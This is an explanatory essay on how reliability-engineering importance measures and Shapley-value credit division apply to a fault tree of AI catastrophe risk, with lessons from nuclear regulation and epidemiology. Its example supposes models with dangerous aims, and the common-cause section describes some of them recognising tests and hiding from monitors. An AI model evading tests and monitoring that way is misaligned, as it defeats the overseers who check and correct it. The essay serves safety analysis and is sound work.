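For the safeguards, 0.3 × 2.39 + 0.7 / 2.47 = 1. Two measures with the same RRW can have the same RAW only if they fail equally often, unless the RRW is exactly 1, in which case neither measure affects the risk. Any two of the failure probability, RAW and RRW determine the third, so a reader can check whether published values are consistent.

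A weak measure can have a high RRW. Account bans, one of the three defences that make up the safeguards in the split tree, fail 80% of the time and cut the risk by only 13%. But perfect bans would stop every misuse attempt, so bans have an RRW of 2.47 and a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.60, both the same as for the safeguards as a whole. An advocate could truthfully say that bans have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 60%, and many listeners would think this means bans already prevent most of the risk.

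### Translating "cuts the risk by a quarter"

The risk without a measure is R(fails), so

relative risk reduction = (R(fails) − R) / R(fails) = 1 − 1/RAW

A measure that cuts the risk by a quarter therefore has a RAW of 4/3, one that halves it has a RAW of 2, and one that cuts it tenfold has a RAW of 10. In the example, the RAW values correspond to the same reductions we found earlier by removing each measure, from 58% for the safeguards to 28% for monitoring.

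Fussell-Vesely importance is easy to confuse with the relative risk reduction because both are percentage cuts in risk. Screening already reduces the risk from 7.88% to 4.94%, a relative risk reduction of 37%. Perfect screening would reduce it from 4.94% to 2%, which gives a Fussell-Vesely importance of 60%. The two percentages have different denominators and describe different changes, so it would be a mistake to add them or substitute one for the other.

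The relative reduction can be split into two parts that are easier to argue about:

relative risk reduction = (1 − q) × (R(fails) − R(works)) / R(fails)

The first factor is how often the measure works. The second is the share of the risk that a perfect version would remove if no such measure existed now. For screening, the product is 0.5 × 75%, or about 37%. A critic of the claim that screening cuts the risk by 37% could therefore question whether suppliers stop half of the dangerous orders they receive, or whether three quarters of the risk without screening depends on such orders.

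This gives a quick test of any claim about a single measure. The relative reduction in risk can't be larger than the probability that the measure works. If a monitoring system catches only 20% of the incidents it is supposed to catch, it can't cut the total risk by 25%, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. It could cut the risk by 20% only if every route to catastrophe had to get past it.

The overall risk, R, also limits the relative reduction from any existing measure. Contini and Matuzas point out that RAW can't exceed 1/R, since no probability can be greater than one, so the relative reduction can't exceed 1 − R. This hardly matters in the example, where the limit is 95%. But some people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% even with today's safety measures, and they can't consistently say that one of those measures has cut the risk by more than half. For someone who puts it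 at 90%, the limit is a 10% reduction.

Two measures that each cut the risk by a quarter may leave very different room for improvement. Suppose one fails 10% of the time and the other 50%. Both have a RAW of 4/3, but the equation from Contini and Matuzas gives an RRW of 1.04 for the reliable measure and 1.5 for the unreliable one. Perfecting the reliable measure would lower the present risk by about 4%, compared with a third for the unreliable one. A donor looking for room to improve would therefore prefer the unreliable measure, while a regulator worried about companies abandoning their safeguards would care equally about both.

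All this assumes the measure is already in place. A proposed measure has a RAW of exactly 1 in the present tree, because an absent measure counts as failing every time. The analyst can put its expected failure probability into the tree and calculate RAW as if the proposal had gone ahead. RRW in the present tree measures the most the proposal could reduce the risk. For example, if nobody screened orders today, the risk would be 7.88% and screening would have an RRW of 3.9, so even perfect screening could not cut the risk by more than 75%.

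### Small changes to several events

A funder may want to improve several measures slightly instead of removing or perfecting one. The differential importance measure (DIM) is for this case. Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, a 2011 survey for the Finnish research centre VTT, describes it as the fraction of the total change in a system's failure probability that comes from the change in one event. For each event,

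DIM = (Birnbaum importance × change in the event's probability) / (sum of these products over all the events that change)

The analyst has to say what kind of change to compare. The two obvious choices are to lower every failure probability by the same number of percentage points, or by the same proportion:

| Safety measure | DIM, equal changes in percentage points | DIM, equal proportional changes |
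|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Supply screening | 24% | 30% |
| Testing before release | 20% | 20% |
| Monitoring in use | 16% | 20% |

The measures rank as they do under Birnbaum importance when each failure rate changes by the same number of percentage points, and as they do under criticality importance, including the ties, when each changes by the same proportion. The first column is the right one if cutting a failure rate from 50% to 49% is about as hard as cutting one from 30% to 29%, and the second is right if eliminating a tenth of the failures is about equally hard for every measure.

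The DIM of several safety measures together is the sum of their individual DIMs, a property the other importance measures lack. A programme that improved both testing and monitoring by one percentage point would therefore account for 20% + 16% = 36% of the fall in risk from improving all four measures by one point. This makes DIM convenient for assessing a law or research programme that affects several events in the tree.

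DIM works only for small changes, however. Lowering all four failure probabilities by one percentage point reduces the risk by 0.241 points, very close to the 0.244 points obtained by adding the separate effects. Halving all four reduces the risk by 3.69 points, but adding the separate effects gives 4.88 points, which would leave almost no risk. Dividing the credit for large reductions therefore needs another method, such as the Shapley value from game theory. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) made an early connection between game theory and reliability engineering.

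### How US nuclear regulation uses them

American nuclear plants are a clear example of importance measures determining what people have to do. Regulators traditionally classed equipment as "safety-related" or not, and safety-related equipment had to meet requirements beyond normal industrial practice. Section 50.69, a rule published in the Federal Register in November 2004, lets plant owners sort their equipment by its effect on risk instead. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, published a method for doing this in 2005. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the method for trial use in 2006, with conditions.

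Under this scheme, safety-related equipment that turns out to matter little for risk no longer has to meet the special requirements. It still has to work, but the rules that apply to it are broader and provide less assurance. The scheme can also label equipment significant even if the traditional classification left it out.

NEI applies three numerical tests to each component. The risk is mainly the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the reactor's fuel. Owners also run the tests on the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material.

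| Test | Threshold | What exceeding it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely, added up over all the ways the component can fail | 0.005 | Perfecting the component would lower the risk by more than about 0.5% |
| RAW, the highest for any one way of failing | 2 | Without the component, the risk would more than double |
| RAW for several components failing from a shared cause | 20 | If they all failed together, the risk would rise more than twentyfold |

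A component that exceeds any one threshold is a candidate for the significant class. NEI also accepts RRW in place of Fussell-Vesely, since one converts directly into the other. A Fussell-Vesely value of 0.005 corresponds to an RRW of about 1.005.

NEI illustrates the tests with a valve that can fail to open, fail to stay closed, be out of service for maintenance, or fail to open together with one or both of two similar valves. None of these failures has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, which is below the threshold, but their sum is about 0.011, more than twice the threshold. Adding up the values prevents an owner from making a component look unimportant by listing its failures separately. The valve's own RAW is 1.7, but the failure of all three valves together has a RAW of 54. The valve therefore counts as significant on two of the three tests.

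A component below all three thresholds can go into the low class only after two more checks. The owner first has to repeat the calculation with higher and lower rates of human error and shared failures, and with no equipment out for maintenance. A panel then reviews the result together with engineering considerations that the calculation may leave out, such as whether enough independent layers of protection remain.

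In the example tree, all four measures have Fussell-Vesely values at least 78 times the threshold, but only the model safeguards have a RAW above 2. That Fussell-Vesely threshold, 0.005, is useful in a plant with many components, most of which contribute almost nothing. In a tree with six events, every event would count as significant. NEI took its thresholds from values already accepted in similar applications, and AI safety has no such precedents. A RAW threshold of 2 would also be demanding for AI measures, because it would exclude any that cuts the risk by less than half.

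Relative thresholds also don't reflect the size of the baseline risk. A component with a RAW of 2 doubles the risk if it fails, whether that means going from one accident in a million years to two or from one in a thousand years to two. EPRI's *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288*, which answer questions about a newer sorting method for pressure-holding parts such as pipes, include absolute limits, such as a proposed criterion for parts that contribute less than one in a million per year to the core damage frequency. An absolute limit would be much harder to apply to AI than a relative one, because people disagree about the total risk by factors of ten or more.

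In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing that, according to Power Magazine, covers the part of the regulations containing section 50.69.

### What practitioners warn about

A large plant model can contain so many cut sets that software drops the least likely ones to finish the calculation. This truncation barely affects the calculated total risk, but it can badly distort the calculated importance of measures that almost never fail.

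Suppose the example tree had a third route, in which thieves try to steal a dangerous model. The chance of a serious attempt is 10%, the developer's security fails to stop one in 10,000 attempts, and a successful theft leads to catastrophe, so the route's probability is one in 100,000. An analyst who ignores every route less likely than one in 10,000 would leave this one out and give the security no credit. The total risk would still be 4.94% to two decimal places, but without the security it would be 14.4%. Security therefore has a RAW of 2.9 and cuts the risk by 66%, more than any of the other four measures.

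NEI recommends a cut-off five orders of magnitude below the total risk when calculating Fussell-Vesely importance, which in this example would keep the theft route. It also warns that RAW may be too low if the software calculates it from a stored list of cut sets, and suggests that fully recalculating the risk without the component may sometimes be the best solution. An AI risk analyst with a small tree wouldn't need to truncate it to save computation, but could still omit routes, because people tend to list the ones that still worry them. If a measure works so well that nobody worries about the route it blocks, the tree will probably omit both.

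The security example also shows why NEI uses Fussell-Vesely and RAW together. Security has a Fussell-Vesely importance of only 0.0002, far below the threshold, because improving it further would barely reduce risk, but its RAW is above the threshold because risk would rise a lot if security were neglected.

Overestimating the risk from one route may be reasonable when estimating total risk, but it biases the shares and can hide the importance of safety measures on other routes. NEI describes a plant whose calculated risk comes mostly from internal flooding, which analysts have deliberately overestimated as a precaution. It recommends calculating the importance measures both with and without the dominant contributor. In the example tree, suppose a cautious analyst raises the probability of a model with dangerous aims from 0.1 to 0.5. The total risk becomes 12.7%, and the relative risk reduction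 from screening falls from 37% to 18%, although screening itself has not changed. If the analyst excludes the loss-of-control route, screening cuts the remaining risk by 50%.

Which component ranks first can depend on the importance measure. Karanta works through an example with invented probabilities, the control system of a nuclear reactor on a spacecraft. The top event is that the reactor fails to shut down when its fuel is too hot. Fuel temperature ranks first on Fussell-Vesely and RRW because the top event can't happen unless the fuel is hot. The temperature sensor ranks first on Birnbaum importance and RAW because a sensor fault is less likely than hot fuel in this model, so making the fault certain raises the risk more. An engineer who reported only one ranking would mislead a manager whose question called for the other.

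Rankings also change when people act on them. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä of Finland's nuclear regulator point out that improving a component because of its importance changes the importance measures themselves. If the developer in the example halves the failure probability of the safeguards from 0.3 to 0.15, the total risk falls to 3.47%. The safeguards' Fussell-Vesely importance drops from 0.60 to 0.42, since less remains to be gained from improving them, while their RAW rises from 2.39 to 3.40, since more now depends on them. Their Birnbaum importance stays at 0.098. The relative risk reduction from screening falls from 37% to 30%, even though screening itself has not changed. Anyone quoting a share therefore needs to date it and recalculate it after any substantial change to the other safety measures.

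These standard calculations also assume that failures are independent. *The Extension of Commonly used Measures of Importance for Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory* (Lunt and Andrews, 2023) notes this assumption and proposes versions for systems with dependent failures.

None of the formulas includes cost. RRW is especially easy to misuse here because it gives the benefit of making a measure perfect, even if no amount of money could achieve that. For small improvements, an analyst can account for cost by multiplying a measure's Birnbaum importance by the fall in failure probability that a given sum would buy. Suppose a million dollars would lower the failure probability of the safeguards from 30% to 29%, or that of screening from 50% to 47%. The safeguards have the higher Birnbaum importance, but spending the money on them would reduce the total risk by 0.10 percentage points, compared with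 0.18 for screening.

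## Why do the shares not add up, and can credit be divided?

Each figure so far in the example describes one safety measure, and the figures cannot meaningfully be added together. The relative risk reductions are 58% for the model safeguards, 37% each for supply screening and testing before release, and 28% for monitoring. They sum to 160%, but no set of measures can remove more than 100% of the risk.

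Part of the trouble is that the percentages have different denominators. Each one compares the present risk of 4.94% with a different alternative, from 11.8% without the safeguards to 6.88% without monitoring. Percentage points put the four measures on a common scale. Together they lower the risk from 28% to 4.94%, a reduction of 23.06 points. But the points don't add up either:

| Safety measure | Points removed if added first | Points removed if added last |
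|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 12.60 | 6.86 |
| Supply screening | 9.00 | 2.94 |
| Testing before release | 4.80 | 2.91 |
| Monitoring in use | 4.00 | 1.94 |
| Sum of the four | 30.40 | 14.65 |
| Actual reduction from all four | 23.06 | 23.06 |

A measure is "added first" if none of the others exists yet, and "added last" if the other three are already in place. Taking one measure out of the complete tree, as we did to get the 37% for screening, gives its last-added contribution. If four advocates each report their own measure's last-added contribution, their claims add up to 8.4 points less than the total reduction, whereas first-added contributions add up to 7.3 points more.

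### Measures that overlap and measures that need each other

The gap arises mainly because measures on the same route partly substitute for each other. If testing and monitoring are in place but the model has no safeguards, screening lowers the risk from 21.6% to 11.8%, or by 9.8 percentage points. With the safeguards in place, fewer attempts reach the suppliers, so screening lowers the risk by only 2.9 points.

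Measures on different routes help each other slightly. Testing removes 4.8 points on its own and 5.8 points if the safeguards and screening are both in place. Preventing a loss of control achieves little in a decade when terrorists cause a catastrophe anyway, so testing removes more risk when misuse is less likely. This effect is small when the risks are small.

A joint importance measure puts a number on such interactions. Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, use one to work out how the failure of one component allows another to cause an accident. For two measures, with everything else in the tree unchanged, it is

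joint importance = R(both fail) − R(only the first fails) − R(only the second fails) + R(neither fails)

The joint importance of the safeguards and screening is 21.6 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 19.6 percentage points. A positive value means each measure matters more when the other has failed, as with a backup. Multiplying 19.6 by 0.7 and 0.5, the probabilities that the two measures work, gives 6.9 points, which is how much less screening contributes once the safeguards are in place. For the safeguards and testing, which are on different routes, the joint importance is −0.5 points.

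Some measures work only together. Suppose monitoring consists of software that raises an alarm and staff who can shut the model down, and neither is any use alone. Each contributes nothing if added first but the full 1.9 points that monitoring removes if added last, so advocates of each can claim the same 1.9 points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gives a business example of the same double counting. Two departments and an exchange rate each contribute one factor to a product, which grows from 4 × 1 × 1 to 5 × 12 × 1.5, an increase of 86. Crediting each factor with the change it makes when the other two are already at their final values gives a total of 130.5.

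So the sum of last-added contributions is too low when measures mostly back each other up and too high when they mostly depend on each other.

### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether cases of a disease can be divided into shares due to smoking, diet or work. Their usual tool is the attributable fraction, the proportion by which cases would fall if nobody had been exposed to a given cause. It has the same form as Fussell-Vesely importance, the proportion by which risk would fall if a given measure worked perfectly.

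Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain why such fractions overlap. They define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, much as a minimal cut set produces the top event. Their hypothetical example gives rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years:

| | Doesn't drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
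|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. If the differences are causal, their rate would be 3 if they had never smoked, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Their rate would be 4 if they had never drunk, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two fractions sum to 142% because some cases needed both causes, and avoiding either one would have prevented them.

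Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has no upper limit, and the same is true of a fault tree. In the example, the Fussell-Vesely values of the four measures sum to 198%, or almost 300% with the two starting conditions included. Each further necessary step on the misuse route would add another 60 percentage points.

Forgetting this can lead people to wrongly subtract the known shares from 100% to find what is left for other causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% remained for work. Rothman and Greenland call this objection fallacious because a workplace exposure and smoking can both contribute to the same case. It is the same mistake to argue that, because alignment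 research and regulation already account for 90% of the possible reduction in AI risk, at most 10% is left for supply screening.

Shares can fail to add up even without overlap, if they are calculated with different denominators. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which a fifth of the population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, another 30% has one that triples it, and nobody has both. The paper calculates fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, although the two exposures together account for only about 44% of cases. The sum is too high because each exposure's extra cases are divided by a total that omits the extra cases from the other. Dividing by all cases gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%. It is therefore worth checking the denominators before attributing a strange total to interactions.

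One solution is to divide the total among combinations of causes instead of single causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pie weights", which sum to exactly 100%. Similarly, a fault tree can show how much each route contributes: 3% for misuse and 2% for loss of control, ignoring the small chance of both. This avoids double counting, but it shows only that screening belongs to the larger route, misuse, and not how much screening itself contributes.

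### The Shapley value

The other solution is to average each measure's credit over the orders in which the measures could have been added. Eide and Gefeller introduced average attributable fractions in epidemiology in 1995. These fractions follow the same rule as the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation in a game. An analyst adds the measures one by one in a given order, credits each with the fall in risk when it is added, then repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

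Here is one of the 24 possible orders for the four measures in the example:

| Measure added | Risk before | Risk after | Credit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 28.00% | 15.40% | 12.60 |
| Testing before release | 15.40% | 9.76% | 5.64 |
| Supply screening | 9.76% | 6.88% | 2.88 |
| Monitoring in use | 6.88% | 4.94% | 1.94 |

The credits add up to 23.06 points in any order, because each step starts where the previous one ended. If the same four measures were added in reverse order, monitoring would get 4.00 points, screening 9.50, testing 2.70 and the safeguards 6.86.

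It isn't necessary to go through all 24 orders separately, because the credit for a measure depends only on which others are already present. For n measures, the formula is

Shapley value of a measure = sum over every set S of other measures of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × (risk with S − risk with S and the measure)

where s is the number of measures in S. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the measures in S come before the one in question. With four measures, it is 1/4 when S contains none or all three of the others, and 1/12 for every other set. For screening:

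(9.00 + 2.94)/4 + (2.70 + 9.60 + 9.50)/12 + (2.88 + 2.85 + 9.80)/12 = 6.10 points

The results for all four are:

| Safety measure | Shapley value (points) | Share of the total reduction | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 9.88 | 43% | 58% |
| Supply screening | 6.10 | 26% | 37% |
| Testing before release | 3.99 | 17% | 37% |
| Monitoring in use | 3.10 | 13% | 28% |

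An advocate can therefore truthfully say both that screening cuts the risk by 37% and that it accounts for about a quarter of the reduction achieved so far. The 37% figure can be used to predict what would happen if suppliers stopped screening. The one-quarter share only divides credit for past risk reduction, and can't be used to predict the effect of removing screening or any other measure.

Four conditions single out the Shapley value among all the ways of dividing a total:

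- *Efficiency*: the credits sum to the total.
- *Symmetry*: two measures that contribute equally to every combination receive equal credit.
- *Null player*: a measure that never changes the risk, whatever else is in place, receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the total is the sum of two parts, such as the reductions in two separate kinds of harm, a measure's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

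The null-player condition can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere (2019) suggests it can in *Shapley values*, an essay on how donors should measure their impact. Giving each of four measures a quarter of the total satisfies the other three conditions but would still reward a measure that does nothing.

The number of orders grows quickly with the number of measures, but the formula requires only the risk under each combination of measures. There are 16 combinations for four measures and about a million for twenty. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, consider exact calculation quite feasible for up to about ten risk factors. For larger numbers, they describe averaging over a random sample of orders, and an earlier paper suggested sampling a thousand.

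In the largest worked example here, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) applied the method to ten risk factors for ischaemic stroke in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, using data from patients and matched controls in 32 countries. Together, the factors accounted for 88.6% of strokes. The average fractions divide this total, with 23.0% for high blood pressure, 19.5% for physical inactivity and 1.4% for diabetes. The share for inactivity falls to 16.5% if the calculation ignores the effect of exercise on other risk factors, such as blood pressure. An AI risk analyst likewise has to include side effects in the tree before averaging over orders, such as the monitoring staff also noticing misuse.

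### Counting in halvings

On a single route there is a simpler way to divide the credit, which needs no averaging. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

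p = c × g × e

where c is the probability of a catastrophe, g the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves p. An absolute change, by contrast, has an effect that depends on the other layers: lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times each probability could be halved.

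Halvings add up because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. On the misuse route, screening halves the risk once. The safeguards let through 30% of attempts, which equals log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 halvings. Of the total of 2.74 halvings, 63% come from the safeguards and 37% from screening. The order doesn't matter, since screening halves the risk on this route whether it comes before or after the safeguards. This logarithmic split is exact for any single chain of factors.

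It fails once there is a second route. Testing provides 1.32 halvings of the loss-of-control risk and monitoring provides one, bringing the four measures to 5.06 halvings altogether. If these all applied to the total risk, they would cut it 33-fold. The actual cut, from 28% to 4.94%, is less than sixfold, because halving the risk from one route doesn't change the risk from the other. Multiplying the factors by which the risk would rise if each measure were removed by itself also overstates the cut, giving about 8.4.

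An analyst who prefers ratios can apply the Shapley average to the logarithm of the total risk. In the example, this gives the safeguards 42% of the credit, screening 24%, testing 19% and monitoring 14%. These shares are close to those calculated from percentage points, so the choice of scale makes little difference in this tree.

### How stable are the shares?

The choice of which measures to count matters much more. Suppose the law already guarantees the model safeguards, and the analyst treats them as part of the background. The other three measures then lower the risk from 15.4% to 4.94%, with testing getting 41% of the credit, monitoring 32% and screening 27%. Screening ranked well above testing when the safeguards were counted, but now it comes last, because the safeguards have already removed most of the risk on the route it covers. Both calculations are correct. Anyone who claims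 that screening accounts for a quarter of the reduction needs to state which other measures share the credit and what the starting point was.

Grouping can also affect credit, but only slightly in this tree. Splitting the safeguards into refusal training, an output filter and account bans raises their combined credit from 43% to 44% and lowers screening's credit from 26% to 25%. Relative risk reductions are much more sensitive to grouping, since splitting or merging measures can change how the measures rank.

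The shares are far less stable when measures can't work without each other. Sempere imagines a government that vaccinates three million people and a charity whose reminders persuade another 500,000 to come forward. The charity could achieve nothing without the government's clinics, so the two split the 500,000 equally and the charity receives credit for 250,000 vaccinations. But if Sempere counts the government as ten agencies, all necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, even though it has done the same work. In AI safety, a testing institute that depends on a developer's engineers, lawyers and executives could likewise lose most of its credit if the developer were counted as many separate contributors.

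One could also reject the averaging rule. The four conditions lead to the Shapley value, but other conditions that look reasonable lead to different rules. Feldman (2007) shows in *A Theory of Attribution* that consistency across random orders, together with elementary axioms, identifies two rules, the Shapley value and a proportional rule. With only two measures, the proportional rule divides the total in the ratio of what each contributes when added last. On the misuse route alone, where the safeguards and screening together remove 17 points, it gives screening 5.1 points, compared with 6.5 under the Shapley value.

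*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), an overview for people who explain the predictions of machine learning models, questions how well such axioms justify the Shapley value. It presents two wider families of rules that include the Shapley value, the Weber and Harsanyi sets. Rules in the Weber set also average over orders, but they can give some orders more weight than others. In the example, screening's share can be anywhere from 2.7 to 9.8 points, or 12% to 42% of the total, depending on the weights.

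Equal weights are hard to defend as a description of history. If suppliers were screening orders before anyone had built an AI model, the historical order gives screening its full first-added contribution of 9 points, or 39%. The argument for equal weights is that nobody should gain credit by acting early or by waiting for others to act first. People can accept this as a fair way to divide praise among organisations without thinking that it reveals anything about the risk.

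Rothman and Greenland would go further. They describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in fowl that have certain genes and also eat yellow corn, and see no reasonable way to divide its causation between genes and diet. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait as genetic, while a farmer who gives two kinds of feed to one susceptible strain will see it as environmental. The Shapley value would assign half the credit to genes and half to diet because they are equally necessary, but neither farmer would learn anything new about the birds from that split.

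### Credit is a poor guide to funding

Sempere argues for dividing credit because counterfactual impact, the difference one participant makes given what everyone else does, misleads people when several of them act. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. Each donor to the joint project can claim all 15 units, because the project needs both contributions. If both donors choose whatever gives them the larger claim, they produce 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each would receive 7.5 units of credit for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

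Counterfactual impact can also assign no one responsibility for damage. Sempere imagines ten people who each reproduce the language model GPT-2 and release it. The first release does all the damage. Without any one of these people, the other nine would still have caused it, so each person's counterfactual impact is zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. This might be useful to a regulator if ten competing AI companies each argue that the others would have caused the same harm anyway.

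But relying on Shapley values can lead to a bad decision when others have already made their choices. Suppose the first donor has already paid $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. The second donor can now complete that project and produce 15 units, or fund a separate one and produce 10. The second donor's Shapley credit would be 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so choosing by credit would produce 5 fewer units. A defender of Shapley values can reply that the first payment is now fixed, and that with only one decision left open, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. This seems right, but the defender is then conceding that donors should use counterfactual impact once the other decisions are settled. The case for Shapley values is strongest when funders keep reacting to one another, because few of their decisions are ever settled.

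Safety measures in a fault tree don't make decisions, but the funder choosing between them does, and needs to know how much an extra dollar spent on each would reduce the risk. In the example, the safeguards get 43% of the credit and screening gets 26%. But under the cost assumptions we used for Birnbaum importance, spending a million dollars on screening would reduce the risk by almost twice as much as spending it on the safeguards. The Shapley value averages over many combinations of measures, including some with no safeguards at all, and the funder won't be spending money in a world without safeguards.

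Epidemiologists draw the same distinction. Ferguson and O'Connell divide the credit for causing strokes among diabetes, smoking and high blood pressure, and estimate an average fraction of 3.9% for diabetes. If nobody smoked or had high blood pressure, eliminating diabetes would prevent strokes equal to 2.3% of the present number. They call this figure a sequential attributable fraction and suggest using it to decide what to target next, for example after a successful campaign against smoking.

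Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want planners to consider how much it would cost to halve each defence layer's current probability of failure. A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid struck the Earth, hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global, so money would do more good in deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food supplies for afterwards. Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, they expect the cheap improvements in any one layer to run out, so a large budget should be spread over all three. This argument doesn't depend on how much credit each layer deserves for past safety.

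Their rule compares layers against one risk, and they leave open how to allocate resources between different risks. In the example tree, that allocation also depends on the size of each route. Halving the failure probability of the safeguards would lower the total risk by 1.5 points, while halving that of testing would lower it by 1.0, because misuse is the larger route. If halving the safeguards' failure probability cost twice as much as halving testing's, testing would reduce more risk per dollar.

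### Measures that raise the risk on another route

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between layers, some of which they note are harmful. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic may slow the spread of the disease, but may also slow research on a treatment that would make it non-fatal. A tree made only of AND and OR gates can't represent this, because in such a tree a working measure never makes the top event more likely. Engineers call these trees coherent. A non-coherent tree also contains NOT gates, so a component's success can contribute to the accident.

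Beeson and Andrews give the example of a high-pressure gas pipe. If gas leaks, an isolation valve closes to stop the flow to the damaged section and prevent a fire. But closing the valve sends a shock back through the gas, which can rupture the pipe in front of the valve, close to a permanent source of ignition. Engineers therefore install a second valve to relieve the pressure. If the relief valve has failed, the isolation valve can cause a fire even when it works as intended.

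AI safety measures could have similar effects. Suppose that testing a model for dangerous abilities requires the testers to write detailed instructions for attacks, and that some of these leak. In the example, let the leaks raise the chance of a serious misuse attempt from 20% to 24%. The effect of testing then depends on the other measures:

| Measures in place besides testing | Risk without testing | Risk with testing | Effect of testing |
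|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, screening and monitoring | 7.85% | 5.53% | 2.3 points lower |
| Monitoring only | 24.0% | 25.5% | 1.5 points higher |

Testing is still worthwhile when the safeguards and screening are in place, because most of the extra attempts fail. Without those measures, the leaks do more harm than the testing does good. No single percentage can describe testing's contribution, because it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

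Standard importance measures can mislead in such trees. Contini and Matuzas note that Birnbaum importance loses its meaning because it can become negative, and that an early proposal to use its absolute value discards information about how a component matters. Beeson and Andrews instead calculate two values for each component, one for the accidents its failure could cause and one for those its success could cause. An analyst can similarly report two figures for testing. In the full set of measures, testing removes 2.9 points by catching models with dangerous aims and adds 0.6 points through leaks. Reporting both figures is more useful than reporting the net 2.3 because it shows that better security for the test results would recover most of the 0.6 points.

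Beeson and Andrews also warn against repeatedly upgrading whichever component looks worst and recalculating, because this can make a design alternate between versions. In the AI example, a developer worried about leaks might cut back on testing, find that loss of control now dominates the risk, and restore the tests. Comparing complete sets of measures would avoid this and doesn't require dividing credit.

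## What happens when several measures fail from one cause?

Most of the calculations so far assume that safety measures fail independently. The exception was the calculation with skilled attackers, who tended to get past both the model's safeguards and the suppliers' checks. As a result, screening cut the risk by 30% instead of 37%.

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses this picture to examine how much developers gain by stacking several imperfect AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time,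 so nine of the ten add no protection.

Real measures usually lie somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study of oil and gas installations, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor that lets it affect more than one component. For example, extra sand in a pipe (the root cause) can disable two valves at once only if both are in that pipe (the coupling factor). The operator can therefore filter out the sand or put the valves in separate pipes.

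In a cascade, by contrast, one component's failure causes the next to fail. *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance* (Andrews and Lunt, 2024) gives the example of two pumps that share the work of cooling a vessel. When one stops, the other carries a heavier load and becomes more likely to fail.

### Two ways to put a shared cause into the tree

If analysts can name the shared cause, they can give it its own basic event. Each measure then fails if either the shared cause occurs or the measure fails for its own reasons. Hauge and colleagues describe a fire during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. A single hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in the lines, although the incident looked like a set of valve failures. They advise modelling such a unit as a separate source of failure.

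In the example tree, some models with dangerous aims might be able to recognise a test and also hide from the monitors. Suppose a fifth of them can, and that they always defeat both measures. To keep the overall failure rates at 40% and 50%, testing must miss 25% of the remaining models and monitoring 37.5%. The probability that both fail is then

P(both fail) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.275

instead of 0.2. The total risk rises from 4.94% to 5.67%. The relative risk reduction from testing falls from 37% to 28%, and that from monitoring from 28% to 18%, although each measure on its own catches as many dangerous models as before.

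When analysts suspect shared causes but can't list them, they use a parameter instead. The simplest is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that its twins share. If a component fails with probability q, then

shared part = β × q

independent part = (1 − β) × q

The beta factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. Hauge and colleagues note that real events in a group of four often disable only two or three. US nuclear analysts mostly use models with more parameters. One of these, the alpha factor model, gives a separate fraction for each possible number of failed components (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*).

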